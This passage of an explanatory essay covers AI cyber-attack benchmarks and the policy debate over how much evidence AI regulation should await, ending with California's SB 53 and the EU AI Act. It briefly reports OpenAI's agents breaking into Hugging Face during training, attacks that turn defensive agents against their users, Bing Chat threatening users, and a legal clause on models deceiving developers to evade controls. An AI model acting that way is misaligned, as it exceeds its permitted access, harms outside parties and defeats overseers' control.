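Song's group built *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) to measure one step in finding and exploiting software flaws. The benchmark contains 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 software projects. An agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one.

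In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks and GPT-5, with extended reasoning, on 22.0%. LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, gives 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Tech Jack Solutions warns that the scores are not directly comparable, because Anthropic used all the tasks and the original paper's results came from a sample of 300, but the difference in tasks is far too small to explain the increase.

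CyberGym covers only errors in how programs handle memory, mostly in programs written in C and C++. Wang and colleagues cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which these errors account for more than 70% of serious flaws. Languages that manage memory safely prevent most of them, so this is also where secure construction could help most without a full mathematical proof.

The test also illustrates an equivalence class, since the input that shows a developer where the flaw is also gives an attacker a starting point. The agents found 34 previously unknown flaws, some while attempting the benchmark and others in a further search, and Wang and colleagues reported them to the software's maintainers.

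*BountyBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Andy Zhang and colleagues, compares attack and defense more directly, using 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best agents patched 90% of the flaws they were told about and exploited 67.5%. When they had to find a flaw themselves, they succeeded in at most about one case in eight. The higher success rate for patching known flaws favors defenders, but writing the patch was never the slowest part of their work. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers finding, reproducing and patching, with 920 flaws.

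Crashing a program is also much easier than taking control of it. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward a working attack. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could trigger the flaws in the browser software under attack, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any further progress inside the software's protected part. Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% for the newer model of that name, although the test conditions may differ.

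If the scores are even roughly comparable, the head start that Glasswing gave defenders lasted only months. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict dangerous uses of their public models, which should slow attackers, but such restrictions are much harder to enforce on models that anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results Mosk cites, found that the leading Chinese models did about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. That lead may be long enough for a software company to fix its products, but it is much shorter than the 471 days hospitals took to install the fixes.

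The institute also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The first version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. No one was defending the network in the original test, so the results don't show how often such attacks would succeed against a company with a working security team.

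AI has also moved into attacks on cryptography, which Guo and colleagues had set aside as beyond its abilities at the time. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption. That month Anthropic published four results found by an internal Claude model. One is a new attack on some of the mathematical problems behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers, and the other three support the security of related systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the current US standards.

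### When the agent is the problem

Using AI for defense creates new risks. The AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) showed that attackers can turn popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against the people who use them for defense.

An AI agent can also attack without a criminal directing it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's internal training and evaluation. In Song's terms, this was a safety failure. A criminal who uses AI to break into a company has chosen the target and wants the proceeds, so the prospect of arrest or a lower expected profit may deter them. Neither would have deterred OpenAI's agents, and preventing the break-in required better containment.

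The break-in shows that AI agents can penetrate a real company's systems, not just a simulated network. It is weaker evidence for the forecast about attackers and defenders, because it doesn't show how often criminals succeed with the models they can obtain. It also complicates the plan to give defenders the best models first. A developer has to train and test a model before defenders can use it, and these agents did their damage at that stage.

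## How much evidence AI regulation should wait for

A government that acts on the prediction that AI will help attackers first has to act before most of the harm occurs. In her keynote abstract, Song promised a policy proposal for such decisions. She and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University had led the work on the proposal. They published it with Arora and other colleagues in September 2024 as *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a short paper with seventeen authors.

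The proposal grew out of a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. Researchers disagreed about which risks mattered most, whether and when they would occur, and who should be responsible for them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

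### What the proposal recommends

Bommasani and colleagues start from the view that scientists still understand the risks of AI poorly. They set five priorities:

- research on a wide range of risks, from scams and discrimination to biological weapons
- more transparency from developers, perhaps with a registry of capable models
- early warning, through tests before release and reports of harm afterwards
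- defenses, including AI built with stronger assurances of safety and better-protected computer systems
- more trust and cooperation among researchers who disagree about risk

For the research on risks, they recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing technology makes possible. Suppose one group of novices gets an AI model and a search engine, another gets only the search engine, and both attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. If 15% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, the model has added 5 percentage points to the success rate. A test that only checked whether the model answers dangerous questions could not measure this increase, because a search engine may answer them too.

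The result depends on what counts as existing technology. If testers compare each new model only with the previous one, each increase can look small while the total keeps growing.

The proposal ends with four milestones: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a blueprint. The blueprint would list conditions that might arise, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, and match each to a policy response. Bommasani and colleagues give no sample entry, but an invented one might look like this:

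| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Condition | In two independent trials, novices with the model succeed at the stand-in procedure at least 20 percentage points more often than novices with only a search engine |
| Response | The developer may offer the model only to approved biology laboratories |
| End of the restriction | New safeguards reduce the difference to less than 5 points |

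One scientist may put the chance of such a model within two years at 5% and another at 80%, but both can accept the entry because the restriction applies only if the condition occurs. Agreeing beforehand also makes it harder for either to change the standard of proof once the results are in. They would still have to agree on the 20-point figure, which depends on how much damage they expect from an attack and how much they value open access. The entry also has no effect unless somebody runs the trials.

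### The disputed premise

The proposal's most controversial sentence says that "highly committal" policy should rest on evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard". The proposal defines neither term. The reason it gives is that major legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks it addresses.

This is a reasonable worry about laws that are burdensome and hard to reverse. A ban can stop useful work, and companies and agencies that have adapted to a rule may resist changing it. A law can also regulate the wrong things. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computation, so a cost threshold chosen in 2024 would soon have missed models as capable as those it was meant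 to cover.

Requiring strong evidence before regulating AI leads to fewer unnecessary laws, but it also means that lawmakers address more dangers too late. Waiting is harder to justify when the potential harm is irreversible, such as an epidemic, because a government can later repeal a reporting rule that proves needless.

### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize the proposal directly. Their paper also appeared as an ICLR 2025 blog post, and they thank Song and Bommasani for discussions.

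They argue first that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After users found in early 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, such as whether a model states crude prejudices, but subtler bias can survive the training that removes the crude kind. A good safety record can also mislead when failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986.

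These examples all make a technology look safer than it is. Casper and colleagues pay less attention to biases that make it look more dangerous. A researcher who makes a famous model fail dramatically will probably find it easier to publish than one who tries and finds nothing.

Casper and colleagues also argue that waiting can keep evidence from appearing, and this argument is harder to answer. An engineer who describes a danger in an email creates a document that a court may later use against the company, and the paper quotes legal advice that warns companies about this. Without a law that requires such records, a company has a reason not to make them. Regulators then see little evidence of danger, and if they treat this as a reason not to legislate, companies never create the records.

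They also argue that the milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. The AI Risk Repository, a database of risks discussed in the literature, already existed when the proposal called for a classification of risks. This criticism is fair for the first three milestones, which could justify almost any delay. A finished blueprint would be much more definite, but the proposal sets no date for one and doesn't say what lawmakers should do in the meantime.

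Finally, Casper and colleagues found that five of the proposal's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president of AI research, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded technology companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't name the companies. Song is not one of the five, although she later disclosed that she had founded Oasis Labs and was at Virtue AI, an AI security company.

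Readers needed to know about these ties to judge the argument, though the ties don't refute it. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation. That comparison fits this proposal badly, because tobacco companies hid what they knew, while Bommasani, Song and their co-authors wanted AI companies to disclose more.

### Rules that produce evidence

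Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because such rules can supply the missing understanding.

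They list 15 objectives for process regulation. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, have outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a model down. Governments could also protect employees who report violations. Courts could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of other developers, which would give each company a reason to keep up with the best.

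Developers may object that the paperwork is a burden and that the information could lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that if new information persuades lawmakers to act, evidence-based policy is working as intended. The reply is convincing for incident reports and registration, but less so for outside assessment. A law could require an assessment before release, and if there were too few qualified assessors, the wait could delay a model as much as a temporary ban would.

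### How far the two sides converged

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise the state on AI. Their working group, with Song as a senior adviser, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group counted predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, in addition to observed harm. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

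The group recommended public disclosure of safety practices, a system for reporting harm, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Many companies' terms of service prohibit such tests, so a researcher who reports a flaw risks losing access or being sued. The group cited Casper and his co-authors and, like them, drew lessons from tobacco and oil companies that had concealed evidence, though it did not attribute the same motives to AI companies. It also had to update its evidence between the March draft and the final version in June, because the signs that AI could help novices make biological and other weapons had grown stronger.

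In July 2025 all seventeen people who wrote the original proposal published a follow-up article with three members of the working group. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and they argued that policy should speed up the production of evidence. In 2024 they had largely left the content of transparency rules for further study, but now they wanted governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about safety, to monitor harm after release and to protect outside researchers. They did not repeat the demand for a high evidentiary standard.

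The two sides therefore came to agree on most process regulation. The critics had the better argument there, because much of the missing evidence is inside the companies. The two sides still differ on how strongly to compel developers. The follow-up article recommends that governments "incentivize" testing before release, while Casper and his co-authors would let governments require an outside assessment. They also differ on how much weight to give marginal risk. Song and her co-authors treat it as the main measure of whether AI creates a new problem. Casper and his co-authors note that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative, so a government that waits to know it may wait indefinitely.

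The dispute began over how much evidence a substantive rule needs, and that question remains open. A blueprint could specify the amount case by case, but the follow-up article leaves that to future research.

### What is now law

Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* on 29 September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest requirements for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

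| Measure | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Large developers must publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments | Developers must publish a summary of the training data; most information about risk goes to authorities |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Without undue delay |
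| Outside testing | Large developers must disclose how far they used it, but need not use it | Developers must test their models; since August 2026 the European Commission can also test them or appoint independent experts |
| Protection for employees who report problems | Specific protection only for staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protection for those who report violations of the act |
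| Protection for outside researchers who test models | None in SB 53 | None in the AI Act |

California's law includes a form of the marginal risk standard. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if the public can get it in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). Earlier foundation models therefore don't count as existing technology, which keeps a large increase in risk from going unnoticed when each model adds only a little to the one before.

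The duty to report incidents is narrow. An incident that injures nobody generally must be reported only if it causes more than a billion dollars in damage, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not meet this standard, although other developers could learn the most from that kind of event.

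The law also misses many advanced models. Jared Kaplan reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California does not require safety reports for models below that limit. This supports the complaint Song and her co-authors made in 2024 that such thresholds had no solid evidence behind them. Casper and colleagues defended thresholds for process rules on the grounds that a badly chosen one would only cause some unnecessary paperwork, but California's threshold deprives the state of information it wanted. The EU's lower limit covers more models, and the Commission can designate others for different reasons, such as their number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition every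 year, starting by January 2027.

California also began to regulate AI auditors in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws, as reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and the other requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that separate state standards would fragment regulation. The laws may ease the shortage of qualified assessors, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire one.

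Developers and members of the public can already file incident reports through a state website, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. The state's first anonymized summary is due on 1 January 2027.
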